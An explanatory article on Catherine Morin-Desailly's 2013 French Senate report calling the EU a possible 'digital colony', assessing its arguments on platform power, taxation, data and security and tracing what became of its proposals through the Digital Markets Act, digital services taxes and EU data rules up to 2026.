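# Catherine Morin-Desailly's 2013 French Senate report on the European Union as a "digital colony"

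## What did the report mean by calling the EU a digital colony?

*L'Union européenne, colonie du monde numérique ?* ("The European Union, a colony of the digital world?") is a 2013 French Senate report by Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly on Europe's place in the digital economy. Morin-Desailly argued that the European Union (EU) was coming to depend on American internet companies and Asian equipment makers, and risked underdevelopment as more of the economy moved online. She urged the EU to win back its "digital sovereignty" and made 30 proposals for doing so, ranging from competition law and tax to video games.

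Morin-Desailly came to the subject from cultural policy, having spent several years on the Senate's cultural affairs committee and led its group on media and new technologies. She joined the European affairs committee at the end of 2011 and was one of its vice-presidents by March 2013. The committee asked her to study how Europe governs digital matters, and she spent six months on it, with more than seventy hearings in Paris and Brussels. In *Introduction de Mme Catherine Morin-Desailly* (2013), a speech she gave at Unesco five weeks before the report came out, she said she wanted the report to bring about a political awakening. She warned there of the "vassalisation" of the economy by a few computing monopolies, a feudal image rather than the colonial one she used in the report. *L'application stricte du cadre réglementaire numérique de l'Union européenne* (Morin-Desailly and Blatrix Contat,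 2025), written for the same committee, supports strict enforcement of the EU's digital rules.

The Senate registered the 2013 text on 20 March as information report no. 443. A senator can use an information report to gather evidence, criticise the government and make recommendations, but the report commits nobody and has no legal force in France or the EU. The text was not a European resolution, which the Senate adopts to take a formal position on an EU proposal. The committee discussed the text and authorised its publication. The committee's chairman, Simon Sutour, said he approved of most of the conclusions, and the minutes record no vote on the 30 proposals.

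### The quarrel with the Digital Agenda

Morin-Desailly's main target was the EU's existing digital strategy. The European Commission, the EU executive that proposes laws and enforces competition rules, had set it out in *A Digital Agenda for Europe* (2010). Agence Europe's *Commission unveils clear and ambitious digital strategy to help Europe catch up* (2010) described the strategy as an attempt to draw level with the United States, Japan and South Korea. The Commission argued that member states had created their single market before the internet and never completed it online, and it listed about a hundred actions to fix this.

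Morin-Desailly listed the EU's digital targets. By 2020 every European was to have a connection faster than 30 megabits per second, and half of households one faster than 100. By 2015 a fifth of adults were to buy online from another EU country, up from 8% in 2009. Governments were to double their research spending on information technology, to €11 billion. The Commission estimated that a true digital single market could add 5% to the EU's GDP by 2020.

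Morin-Desailly accepted the Commission's diagnosis and most of its actions, but she objected that it had looked at nearly everything from the buyer's side, with faster networks, safer payments and more services to choose from. She asked who cared whether Europe would be a consumer or a producer in this new market. Jean-Ludovic Silicani, the head of the French telecoms regulator, told her much the same thing. He thought the main issue was who captured the value of what ran over the networks, rather than the networks themselves.

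The economic reasoning behind this came from the Inspection générale des finances, the French finance ministry's audit body. It had warned in 2012 that spreading digital tools through the French economy without strengthening the firms that make them would only deepen France's trade deficit, because the extra demand would go to American and Asian goods. Morin-Desailly applied the same reasoning to the whole EU.

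That criticism was mostly fair to the Commission's 2010 text, although its research target did concern producers. But the Commission's tone had changed by the time Morin-Desailly published her report. Neelie Kroes, the commissioner in charge, had asked in a speech in May 2012 whether Europe should be looking for an "Airbus of chips". In its December update, *Digital Agenda for Europe* (2012), the Commission warned that the EU was not positioning itself well enough and risked losing out globally. Morin-Desailly acknowledged the change, but she still could not find any political view of the place Europe ought to occupy, or much of a process for reaching one. Member states were supposed to send directors-general to the group that steered the Agenda, but in practice they sent more junior officials.

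### From free services to lost sovereignty

Morin-Desailly's argument starts from the claim that digital technology is taking over other industries. She borrowed it from the American investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2011 that software was eating the world. The American bookshop chain Borders had handed its online sales to Amazon because it did not consider them strategic, and it closed in 2011. Apple held 64% of the online music market in the second quarter of 2012, and the record companies mostly just supplied it. Morin-Desailly expected the same to happen in cars, education, health care and farming.

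Morin-Desailly was also concerned about concentration. A free service attracts users, who attract more users, and the firm that gets ahead expands into neighbouring markets. Google had added maps, video and email to its search engine, and Apple made the device, the operating system and the online store. Once suppliers can't do without a marketplace, more of them join it, so they compete harder and their margins fall, while the marketplace's owner can charge them more for access. Morin-Desailly admitted that consumers get lower prices as a result, which is why she thought policymakers who focused on consumers would miss the problem.

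If an American company owns the marketplace, the margin leaves Europe, and because these companies booked their profits in low-tax countries, very little of it came back as tax. Data also leave Europe, and Morin-Desailly cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that the personal data companies collected from European users were worth €315 billion in 2011 and might be worth €1 trillion by 2020.

Finally, Morin-Desailly argued that a state's sovereignty now grew or shrank with the number of internet companies on its soil, which strengthened the United States and weakened European states. Bertrand de La Chapelle, a specialist in internet governance, gave her the example of Rojadirecta, a Spanish website that relayed sports matches. Spanish courts had found it legal, but American authorities were still able to seize its domain names in 2011 because the site had bought them through a company in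 the United States. Facebook's terms of use also placed its European users under American jurisdiction.

### Dependence and underdevelopment

Morin-Desailly gave two reasons for the word "colony": Europe was becoming dependent on foreign powers, and it was "perhaps not an exaggeration" to say that Europe risked underdevelopment. She wrote that Europe was on the way to becoming a colony, not that it already was one, and the report's title has a question mark.

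Emmanuel Forest, an executive at the French telecoms and construction group Bouygues, illustrated the dependence when he told Morin-Desailly that Europe's networks must not become motorways on which Chinese lorries carry American goods. Underdevelopment is harder to picture, because she was writing about some of the richest countries in the world. On this point she drew on Stéphane Grumbach, a research director at INRIA, France's national computer science institute, who contrasted Europe with China, which had built its own search engines and social networks. He argued that Europeans were so attached to privacy, and so afraid of files on individuals after the totalitarian regimes of the last century, that they would not work with their own data and gave it away to others. They were also giving up tools of government, such as the ability to follow an epidemic in real time. Since software was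 taking over every activity, he argued, a region that was behind in software would eventually be behind in everything.

These are separate claims and need separate evidence. A country can import nearly all its software and still grow rich by using it well, and some of Morin-Desailly's own figures suggest that France was doing so. The digital economy made up 5.2% of French GDP in 2009 and added more value than energy, transport or agriculture. The consultancy McKinsey had found that three quarters of the value the internet created went to firms that were not internet companies. These figures are hard to reconcile with underdevelopment. Her case for underdevelopment is a forecast that depends on the platforms' owners taking a growing share of everyone else's margins.

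The metaphor fits data fairly well, since Europe sends out raw data and gets finished services back. It fits politics less well, because colonies do not usually fine the coloniser's companies, and two weeks before the report appeared, the Commission had fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking a promise about web browsers. Morin-Desailly was unimpressed, and wondered whether the fine was simply the price Microsoft had been willing to pay to keep competitors out for months.

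### A sovereignty that does not exist in law

A colony lacks sovereignty, but Morin-Desailly acknowledged a legal difficulty in applying that term to the EU. Sovereignty belongs to states with borders, and the EU is not a state, so "European sovereignty" does not exist in law. She called the concept bold but used it to mean the capacity of the member states, or even of the EU itself, to exercise tax, judicial and even cultural authority over European territory. Digital sovereignty is that capacity applied to what happens online.

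The definition is practical because one can check whether a European authority is able to tax a given company or make it obey a court. But the phrase "the member states, or even the EU itself" obscures a disagreement. The EU alone controls competition policy, while the member states control taxes on profits, and Ireland and Luxembourg were benefiting from the arrangements that Morin-Desailly wanted to end. When discussing tax, she argued that states could recover their sovereignty only by sharing it. She also criticized the French government for acting alone when it announced a national law on personal data while the EU was negotiating a regulation that would apply directly in every member state.

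Morin-Desailly's conclusion draws on a rather different idea from Pierre Bellanger, head of the radio group Skyrock and an early theorist of digital sovereignty. He had written that in an interdependent world, a country should also aim to make other nations need it. That requires companies that sell things the rest of the world wants, which courts and tax offices cannot provide. This is why nearly half of the report's proposals concern industry and culture.

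### The figures on market position

Two of her most telling numbers came from the Commission's own Agenda, which, she regretted, had put them in a footnote. Only one of the nine companies making information technology applications in the *Financial Times* list of the world's 500 largest was European, as were four of the 54 websites that Europeans visited most. She said the Commission had published no statistics on European industry's share of the digital market, and took this as a sign of how little it cared.

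Both figures describe the layer where Europe was weakest. They leave out network equipment and telecoms operators, though Europe had several large operators. Morin-Desailly also drew on two broader studies from 2010. One was a report that Jean-Michel Hubert, a former telecoms regulator, wrote for the French prime minister, and the other was *Les opérateurs de réseaux dans l'économie numérique*, a working paper from the economic research institute Coe-Rexecode. These divide the industry into layers, from networks at the bottom to content at the top, and compare the world's regions in each. Europe was losing ground to Asian manufacturers in equipment and to the United States in intermediary services, which include search engines and other platforms. The United States was far ahead in intermediary services, the layer with the highest average net margins.

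This is better evidence than the footnote because it shows where Europe was weak and why that was expensive. It supports the charge of dependence more strongly than the charge of underdevelopment, since Europe could have a low share of one profitable layer and still have a healthy economy around it.

### Books, search and memory

Morin-Desailly thought that what she called the European spirit was at stake, as well as money. Readers need a technical intermediary to reach any digital text, and the digital economy tends to leave only a few intermediaries in business. A handful of companies could then decide, by commercial criteria, what Europeans could read and remember.

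Google announced in 2004 that it would build a universal digital library. Jean-Noël Jeanneney, then president of the French national library, responded by launching a European project, which went online in 2008 as Europeana. By the time of the report, it gave access to about 19 million objects. Images made up 64% of them, texts 34% (including more than 1.2 million complete books), and sound and video the rest. Morin-Desailly conceded that the hope of making Europeana a competitor to Google had faded and that its funding was still in dispute. A committee of experts had estimated that digitising Europe's whole cultural heritage would cost €100 billion and insisted that governments take primary responsibility for it. The Commission responded with a non-binding recommendation.

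She also passed on two stories about Apple from Vincent Montagne, president of the French publishers' association. Apple had reportedly refused to sell a *Lucky Luke* comic because of its caricatures of Black characters. It had also reportedly rejected a picture book in which the toddler T'choupi goes on a picnic, because a filter flagged part of "pique-nique" as a rude word, and then sold it with asterisks in the title. Many European booksellers might also have refused the *Lucky Luke* comic, while the T'choupi rejection was a silly automated mistake. Her concern was that a single foreign shop can make such decisions for a whole market. That concern does not depend on whether Apple was right, but two anecdotes from one interested party are weak evidence for it.

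Her account of Google's search engine contradicts itself. She wrote that PageRank, the algorithm on which Google's founders built the company, sorts results by advertising criteria and not by quality. But in the next paragraph, drawing on the researcher Frédéric Kaplan, she explained that a page ranks higher when more pages cite it, and that a citation counts for more when it comes from a page that itself ranks high. Advertising plays no part in this process. The advertisements come from a second algorithm, which auctions keywords to companies and displays their links above the ordinary results. Kaplan made a good point that Google had put a price on words, but this isn't evidence that money decides the ranking.

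### Whose alarm was it?

Morin-Desailly told the committee that everyone she had heard had sounded the alarm. That is an odd claim to make about Google and Amazon, which were among those she heard, but less so about the rest. Of the 15 professional bodies on the list, 13 represent or support film, television, music, publishing, the press or video games, all sectors with a grievance against the platforms. The network operators Orange, Free and Bouygues wanted a larger share of what the platforms earned over their networks.

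The chapter on competition needs the most careful reading. In it, Morin-Desailly twice relied on Microsoft's head of legal affairs for the view that American regulators handle competition matters better. She also heard from ICOMP, a group of technology companies that had just filed a new complaint against Google in Brussels. Its representatives told her that Microsoft was losing money on its search engine, Bing, and might pull out of Europe, which would complete Google's monopoly. She disclosed that Microsoft belonged to ICOMP, but she left out Google's side of the argument, except to say that it had offered commitments without admitting any abuse.

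Some of Morin-Desailly's support came from people with no commercial interest in the matter. Robert Madelin, who ran the Commission's digital department, told her that Europe's survival in the world market was at stake, and the heads of the French data protection and cybersecurity authorities had their own concerns. The market figures came from the Commission and an economic institute. These sources were enough to support the claim that Europe depended on foreign companies, even without testimony from Microsoft or the publishers.

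The report also contains some slips. Morin-Desailly called Netscape, which made a web browser, one of the first search engines, and counted nuclear power among the fossil fuels. In a footnote she repeated Grumbach's story that the American nuclear "button" ran through the Chinese company Huawei, mentioning a Congressional report without giving a reference. None of this affects the main argument. More awkwardly, she faulted the EU for thinking too much about consumers, yet none of her more than seventy hearings was with a consumer association.

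## What did it propose on platform power and tax, and what became of it?

Eight of the 30 proposals concern the power and taxation of large platforms (the search engines, app stores, marketplaces and social networks through which other businesses reach their customers). The EU has since turned two of them, on fair access to platforms and on open devices, into binding law. Governments fully carried out only one of the four tax proposals, which was to keep to a timetable they had already agreed in 2008.

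### Why competition law seemed too slow

A competition authority that accuses a company of abusing a dominant position must first define the market the company dominates, meaning the set of products that customers would accept as substitutes for one another. Morin-Desailly thought this was very hard to do with internet companies, because they kept launching services with no obvious substitute and mixed software, devices and cloud computing in changing combinations. Most of these services were also free to consumers, whom competition law is meant to protect.

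Morin-Desailly's main example was Google, which had about 90% of online search in the EU. The European Commission opened an investigation in November 2010, and by March 2013 it had received some twenty formal complaints from publishers, map makers, price-comparison sites and travel companies. It had concluded that Google pushed rival specialised search services down its results and gave its own the best positions. It also objected that Google copied rivals' content, tied websites to its advertising with exclusivity clauses and made it hard for advertisers to move their campaigns elsewhere. The Commission was still examining the commitments Google had offered. Morin-Desailly called the delay culpable because the market had consolidated around Google in the meantime.

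The competition commissioner's staff told Morin-Desailly that a settlement would work better than a long court case. In Proposal 4, she therefore recommended a fast, independent procedure to check that companies keep the promises they make when they settle.

Proposal 3 is more radical. Morin-Desailly wanted EU leaders to set political objectives for competition policy, including network security, cultural diversity and the promotion of European digital industry. In one of her examples, the Commission suspected Apple and five publishers of colluding to raise e-book prices, and in December 2012 accepted their promises to stop obstructing discounts. She objected that this would strengthen Amazon, and wanted prices high enough to pay authors and publishers properly. She may well have been right about Amazon, but an authority that overlooked suspected price-fixing for the sake of culture would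 find it hard to enforce the rules against anyone else. The EU never adopted the proposal in this form.

### Platforms as essential facilities

For proposal 5, Morin-Desailly borrowed the idea of an essential facility from the law on railways, ports and telephone networks. An essential facility is infrastructure that rivals need in order to operate and cannot reasonably duplicate, so its owner may have to grant them access. The idea goes back to 1912, when the US Supreme Court told a consortium that controlled the railway junction at St Louis to admit its competitors or dissolve. The European Commission first used it in 1992, for the port of Holyhead in Wales.

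Morin-Desailly suggested applying the reasoning behind EU telecoms rules to some platforms. Those rules already let regulators impose duties on an operator before it had done anything wrong, provided that barriers to entry were high and lasting, the market was unlikely to open up by itself, and competition law could not solve the problem alone. If a business could not survive without appearing on Google, Google should have to offer it access on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and a regulator should check Google's search algorithm in advance. She wanted a European regulator because Google was settling with one country's companies at a time. In France, it had just ended a dispute with newspapers for €60 million, after threatening to drop them from its results.

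She thought Facebook might qualify too. Daniel Kaplan, who ran the French internet foundation FING, talked to her about "unbundling" it, as regulators had done with telephone lines. Robert Madelin of the Commission called the general idea a very important and interesting question.

Morin-Desailly only asks the EU to "consider" such duties, and the proposal's weak point is its test of whether a service is indispensable. Google could reply that its search engine is not, because anybody can type a different address into a browser. Settling that argument could take years, and delay was the problem she wanted to solve.

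In Proposal 6, Morin-Desailly asked that competition authorities protect the neutrality of phones, tablets and connected televisions, but she suggested no new duties. The company that controls a device's operating system stands between the network and the user, and can block one app or promote another. She gave Apple's App Store as an example.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in September 2022. It applies to large platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers", which then have six months to comply with a list of duties.

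| | 2013 proposals | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those with lasting dominance that other businesses cannot do without | Those with €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Timing | Duties apply before any abuse | The same |
| Access | Fair and non-discriminatory terms | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms for app stores, search engines and social networks (Article 6(12)) |
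| Search results | A regulator checks Google's algorithm in advance | Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above similar ones (Article 6(5)), but nobody approves the algorithm beforehand |
| Devices | Competition authorities protect neutrality | Users can remove preinstalled apps and install other app stores, and rivals can use the device's functions (Articles 6(3), 6(4) and 6(7)) |
| Social networks | Possible duties for Facebook | Messaging services must connect with rivals that ask (Article 7), but social networks need not |
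| Disputes | Fast, independent checks on companies that settle | Gatekeepers must offer a way to settle disputes over access terms (Article 6(12)) |
| Regulator | The Commission or a new EU body | The Commission |

The biggest difference is how a company comes under the rules. A company whose turnover and user numbers pass the thresholds is a gatekeeper unless it can show otherwise. The Commission does not have to define a market or prove dominance, the steps that had caused so much trouble with Google. The service must also be "an important gateway" between businesses and users, which is a much easier test to meet than being indispensable. But size is a crude measure, because a very large service may still have strong competitors.

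The DMA's aims are also narrower than Morin-Desailly's. It is meant to keep digital markets fair and open to competitors, whether or not they are European.

### The Google cases and the DMA in practice

Google offered the Commission three rounds of commitments, but the talks collapsed in 2014. A new commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, brought formal charges in 2015, and in June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Google's final appeal in September 2024, almost fourteen years after the investigation began. The judges held that the Commission did not need to meet the strict essential-facilities test that Morin-Desailly had proposed, because Google had let rivals into its search results and then treated them worse than its own service.

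The DMA was supposed to be much faster. According to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), Google's parent company, Alphabet, had to comply from 7 March 2024, and the Commission opened proceedings on 25 March. It sent Alphabet its preliminary findings a year later, and on 23 July 2026 it ruled that Google Search was favouring Alphabet's own services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games.

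The Digital Markets Act case took two years and four months to produce a fine and an order, although the law sets a target of twelve months. The older Google case had been open for almost exactly as long when Morin-Desailly complained about it in 2013 (she rounded it up to two and a half years), but it had produced neither.

The Commission fined Google €460 million for search bias and €430 million for stopping app developers from telling Google Play users about cheaper offers elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). It gave Google 60 days to end both practices. In 2025 it had fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. In a separate competition case, Google lost its final appeal in July 2026 against a €4.125 billion fine for restrictions it had imposed on makers of Android phones. ICOMP's early 2013 complaint had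 covered Google's deals with phone makers.

Google's €890 million fine is less than 0.3% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. It is therefore still worth asking, as Morin-Desailly did about Microsoft, whether a fine is just the price of keeping competitors out. But under the DMA the Commission can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply, which would be difficult to treat as a business expense.

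Apple called for the DMA's repeal in September 2025. It argued that opening its devices to competitors endangered users' privacy and security and had forced it to delay new features in Europe. The Commission replied that the law does not oblige companies to lower their privacy or security standards. American officials complain that the DMA targets American companies, and five of the first seven gatekeepers were American. The other two were ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Booking, which is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent. The Commission answers that the thresholds take no account of nationality.

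A complaint from Google is a bigger problem for Morin-Desailly's argument. Google said in 2024 that airlines, hotels and other businesses had lost up to 30% of their free direct booking clicks because of its changes to search results, while comparison sites had gained. Google has an obvious interest in this figure. But if it is even roughly right, the law has helped one set of intermediaries against another, and the European hotels whose margins worried her still pay commission.

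### How €3 billion in revenue became €4 million in tax

The Conseil national du numérique, which advises the French government on digital matters, estimated in 2012 that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon made €2.5 billion to €3 billion a year in revenue. They paid an average of €4 million a year in French corporate tax. The council thought they might have owed about €500 million if the French tax regime had fully applied to them.

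Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, which in practice means premises and staff. Suppose a hotel in Nice pays Google €100 for advertising. The hotel signs its contract with Google's Irish company, so the €100 counts as Irish revenue. The Irish company has, say, €20 in costs and pays €70 in royalties for Google's software and brand to a sister company in a place that barely taxes profits. Royalties are a deductible expense, so Ireland's 12.5% tax applies to the remaining €10 and brings in €1.25. France can tax only the fee that Google's French office receives for its support work. In the version known as the "double Irish" with a "Dutch sandwich", the money went from one Irish company to another through a Dutch one, so that it could leave the EU untaxed.

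The council's €500 million tax estimate looks too high. At the 2011 French rate of 34.4%, it implies profits of about €1.45 billion, around half of the four companies' revenue. Google and Apple had operating margins of about 31% that year, and Amazon's was under 2%. Unless the council was counting other taxes as well, a 31% margin for all four would have put the bill closer to €300 million, which is still more than sixty times what they paid.

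### The virtual permanent establishment

Nicolas Colin and Pierre Collin, two senior officials, delivered a report on digital taxation to the French government in January 2013. They proposed a new legal category, the virtual permanent establishment. It would let a country tax a company that provided a service there using data from the regular and systematic tracking of local internet users, even if the company had no office or staff in the country. They reasoned that users do unpaid work for the company when they supply data, and that users, unlike patents, stay where they are.

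This would give France the right to tax Google, but the royalties could still reduce the French profit to nothing. Morin-Desailly therefore wanted tax authorities to treat a company's users in France as an asset located there, and to attribute a share of the profit to them. In the hotel example, the profit before royalties is €80. If the authorities attributed a quarter of it to French users, France would tax €20 and collect almost €7. She left it to international negotiators to decide how to calculate the share, which would largely determine how much tax France could collect.

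In 2017 a Paris court cancelled a €1.1 billion tax demand on Google because its Irish company had no permanent establishment in France, which showed how little the existing rule could do. Google still paid €965 million in 2019 to settle its French tax disputes, a little over half of it as a fine.

### Why a European tax and not a French one?

Philippe Marini, who chaired the Senate's finance committee, had proposed a French tax on online advertising and a 0.25% tax on online retail sales, which he expected to raise €20 million and €100 million a year respectively. Morin-Desailly thought these sums were too small to pay for much, and that collecting them would depend on the goodwill of foreign companies. She also expected the big platforms to pass the cost on to French customers. Parliament had repealed an earlier advertising tax in 2011 for fear that small French businesses would end up paying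 it.

Colin and Collin also suggested a national tax to strengthen France's negotiating position. Companies would pay for each user they tracked, with a lower rate for those that handled data well. Morin-Desailly reported that critics found the proposal too vague about who would pay and what would be taxed. Orange and Free wanted a charge on bandwidth, but she pointed out that this would fall mainly on video and barely affect online shops or social networks.

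Proposal 15 asks the Commission to propose a European digital tax, with the proceeds going to fast networks and cultural works. Madelin thought a tax would drive the big American internet companies out of the EU. Morin-Desailly replied that the European market, with 500 million consumers, was too large for them to abandon. Her reply addresses the risk of companies leaving, but she had no answer to the problem that they could pass on a European tax as easily as a French one.

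Any EU tax needs the agreement of every member state, and Ireland and Luxembourg had nothing to gain from one. Morin-Desailly suggested enhanced cooperation, a procedure in which at least nine states go ahead without the others. Her model was a tax on financial transactions, for which eleven states had just chosen this procedure. Ten years later, those states had still not agreed on the tax.

She was less persuasive about the Commission's plan for a common corporate tax base, which would have divided a company's profits among member states according to its workforce, physical assets and sales. She objected that the formula ignored patents, brands and other intangible assets, which digital companies used to lower their tax. But leaving these out was arguably a strength, because a company would then gain nothing by moving its patents from France to Ireland.

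### What governments did

Proposal 12 asked member states to keep to their timetable for reforming value added tax (VAT), and they did. Until 2015, a company selling digital music or e-books charged VAT at its own country's rate. This helps explain why Amazon and Apple's iTunes were in Luxembourg, where the standard rate was 15%, against 19.6% in France. Since 1 January 2015, the customer's country has set the rate and received the tax, although the seller's country kept a shrinking share until the end of 2018.

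Proposal 13 called for the large member states to jointly pressure the countries that helped companies avoid tax. In 2014 Ireland announced that it would close the "double Irish" tax arrangement, but gave companies already using it until 2020. The tax commissioner's staff had told Morin-Desailly that the Commission was powerless against legal tax avoidance. But in 2016 the Commission used competition law to rule that Ireland's tax treatment of Apple was an illegal subsidy, and ordered Ireland to recover €13 billion. The Court of Justice upheld the order in September 2024.

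In March 2018 the Commission proposed something close to the virtual permanent establishment. A company would be taxable in any member state where it had €7 million in yearly digital revenue, 100,000 users or 3,000 business contracts. These thresholds replaced Colin and Collin's test of whether the company tracked users. Until this rule came into force, the EU would apply a 3% tax to revenue from online advertising, intermediary services and the sale of user data. Ireland and the Nordic members resisted, and finance ministers gave up on a common tax in March 2019.

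France then introduced its own tax, which Morin-Desailly had thought unwise. Since 2019, groups with at least €750 million in digital revenue worldwide and €25 million in France have paid 3% of their French revenue from advertising and intermediary services. Because the tax is on revenue, royalty payments do not reduce it. Amazon soon raised its fees for French sellers by 3%, and Google later added a 2% charge to advertisements shown in France, so she was right that customers would pay. She was too pessimistic about the yield, which Erculisse (2026), in *La taxe GAFAM pourrait passer de 3 % à 15 %*, put at about €890 million a year. The big American companies did not leave, though a 3% tax in one country is a weak test of Madelin's prediction.

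Proposal 14 sought a solution through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose model treaty sets the rules on permanent establishments. More than 130 countries reached an agreement there in 2021. One half would have let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals with customers there, even if the companies had no local office. Governments missed the June 2024 deadline for signing a treaty to implement this, and President Trump withdrew American support in January 2025. The other half, a minimum tax of 15%, took effect in the EU in 2024, but in January 2026 governments agreed to exempt American groups from most of it.

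### Tariffs and new taxes in 2026

Madelin had worried about how American companies would react to a tax, but their government reacted more strongly. The United States prepared tariffs on French cosmetics and handbags in 2020 and then suspended them. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax, whatever trade deals it has signed. The Supreme Court had struck down his country-by-country tariffs in February, so he would need a different legal basis.

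The National Assembly's finance committee still voted to raise the digital services tax from 3% to 15%, which would have brought in about €4 billion. The full Assembly rejected the increase in late October, according to *Les géants du numérique ne seront pas davantage taxés* (Musset, 2026).

On 30 October the Assembly adopted a different tax, on companies that send data to French internet users. Parlons Jeux's *Taxe sur les données numériques* gives the rate as €0.055 per gigabyte and the vote as 11 to 10, with the government against. The vote was on an amendment to the 2027 budget bill, so it alone did not enact the tax. The tax is close to the bandwidth charge that Morin-Desailly had criticized, and her objection still holds. An hour of high-definition video uses about 3 gigabytes and would cost the sender around 17 cents, while a search engine could deliver some 3,000 one-megabyte pages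 of results for the same amount.

The proposal for a European tax has also returned. On 21 November 2026 António Costa, the president of the European Council, was preparing to propose a tax on digital giants as part of a deal on the EU's next budget, according to Boursorama's *Budget européen* (2026). It would still need the agreement of all 27 governments, including Ireland's.

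## What did it propose on data, security, industry and governance, and what became of it?

The other 22 proposals cover personal data, network security, public purchasing, culture and EU institutions. The EU has adopted several of them in some form, usually years later and with weaker wording. American law still applies to European data held by American companies, a problem Morin-Desailly called fundamental.

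### Why European servers do not protect European data

Cloud computing means renting storage, computing power or software over a network. Suppose a French hospital keeps its records with an American cloud company, in a data centre near Paris. French and EU law apply there, but Morin-Desailly pointed out that American law still applies to the company. It must hand over the records if an American authority orders it to, even if that breaks EU law.

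Morin-Desailly relied on a 2012 study by the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam. Since 2008, American agencies had been able to collect data on foreigners abroad without suspecting them of anything, and the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches did not protect them. A company came under American jurisdiction if it was American or had an office in the United States, and possibly if it did business there systematically.

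This is why she rejected French industry minister Arnaud Montebourg's demand that companies process data in the territory where people produce it. She said he was fighting the wrong battle, because moving the servers would not change who could give orders to their owner. She was right, although European inspectors and courts can reach local servers more easily. But the Amsterdam study raises a problem for her own remedy, a European cloud industry, because a French cloud company that opened an office in New York would also come under American jurisdiction.

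The law was less settled in 2013 than she suggested, at least for ordinary criminal cases. That December an American judge ordered Microsoft to produce emails it stored in Dublin, but Microsoft won on appeal in 2016. Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires companies to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is stored. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He added that this had never happened.

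The European Commission (2026) now makes Morin-Desailly's argument. It warns that the dominant cloud companies are subject to foreign data-access laws that may conflict with EU rights, and that a decision made abroad could interrupt their services in Europe.

### Proposal 17 and Article 48

A leaked 2011 draft of the EU's data protection regulation restricted transfers of data to foreign authorities, but the Commission dropped the safeguard before publishing its proposal. Morin-Desailly wanted to restore it. Her Proposal 17 would have barred companies from sending data out of the EU at the request of a foreign court or authority unless an international agreement, a mutual legal assistance treaty (which lets one country's authorities ask another's for evidence) or a supervisory authority expressly authorised it.

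The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restores part of this. Under Article 48, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. But the article still allows transfers on other legal grounds, such as important reasons of public interest, so it is not really a ban. A company that breaks the transfer rules risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, double the maximum in the 2012 draft. The fine makes it more expensive to obey an American order, but the company still has to choose between breaking American law and breaking EU law.

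She also wanted an agreement that would protect Europeans' data when American authorities requested it. One came into force in 2017, but it covers data that police and judicial authorities exchange with each other, not orders sent directly to cloud companies. The EU and the United States opened talks on those orders in 2019.

### Safe Harbor and its successors

Since 2000, American companies had been able to import European data under Safe Harbor by certifying that they followed a list of privacy principles. Morin-Desailly wrote that American surveillance law had reduced this protection to nothing. The Court of Justice largely agreed in October 2015, when it struck down Safe Harbor in a case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. It struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020.

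The third version, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It relies on an order by President Biden that limited surveillance and set up a body to hear Europeans' complaints. A president can revoke that order at any time. In January 2025, Trump removed the Democratic members of the board that oversees surveillance and privacy, which left it without a quorum. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who had challenged it, appealed.

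### Owning data and suing together

Morin-Desailly decided against giving people a property right in their personal data, even though Facebook can give itself a licence to use it. The French and European data protection authorities had warned her that such a right would make it easier for people to sign away their protection, because they could sell their data. She also accepted the argument that personal data are inseparable from the person.

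She preferred collective legal action, and Proposal 18 would have let internet users jointly challenge terms of use that were too complicated or kept changing. Under an EU directive that has applied since June 2023, consumer associations and other approved bodies can seek an injunction or compensation for a group of consumers, including for breaches of the GDPR. Users cannot start such a case themselves, and each country has its own procedure. France missed the deadline to implement the directive and changed its law only in 2025.

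Courts did not always need the directive to act against platforms' terms. In 2018 and 2019, a Paris court struck out hundreds of clauses from the terms of Twitter, Google and Facebook, in cases that the consumer association UFC-Que Choisir had brought under older French law.

### Routers and risky suppliers

Senator Jean-Marie Bockel, who had written a report on cyberdefence, wanted the EU to ban Chinese routers that lacked full security guarantees. Morin-Desailly thought Europe depended too much on foreign equipment for such a ban. In proposal 8, she asked that buyers of core routers, which direct traffic at the centre of a network, choose only models that a security authority had labelled safe.

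She also repeated Bockel's warning that a router could contain a surveillance device nobody could detect. This is a problem for her proposal, because no laboratory can certify the absence of something it can't detect. A useful label would have to assess the supplier as well as the machine.

Governments eventually began to assess suppliers. In 2019 France started requiring operators to get the prime minister's permission for 5G equipment. The EU's 2020 guidelines advised governments to consider whether a foreign state could put pressure on a supplier, but they were voluntary, and by June 2023 only ten countries had used them to restrict a supplier. The Commission then named Huawei and ZTE as high-risk. In January 2026 it proposed a law that would force mobile operators to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment, which is closer to the ban Bockel proposed than to the label Morin-Desailly proposed.

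Proposal 7, for stricter security duties on operators of vital services, became law more easily. The Commission had already proposed a directive on this in February 2013. The EU adopted it in 2016 and extended it to more sectors in 2022.

### Visa, Mastercard and the missing proposal

None of the 30 proposals concerns payments, although Morin-Desailly called them a real issue of sovereignty. Visa handled 35% of card payments in the EU and Mastercard 22%. In August 2011 both suspended card payments for the Syrian authorities on the orders of the US Treasury. Each payment also generated about 150 items of data, some 50 of them commercially useful, the French bank card group told her.

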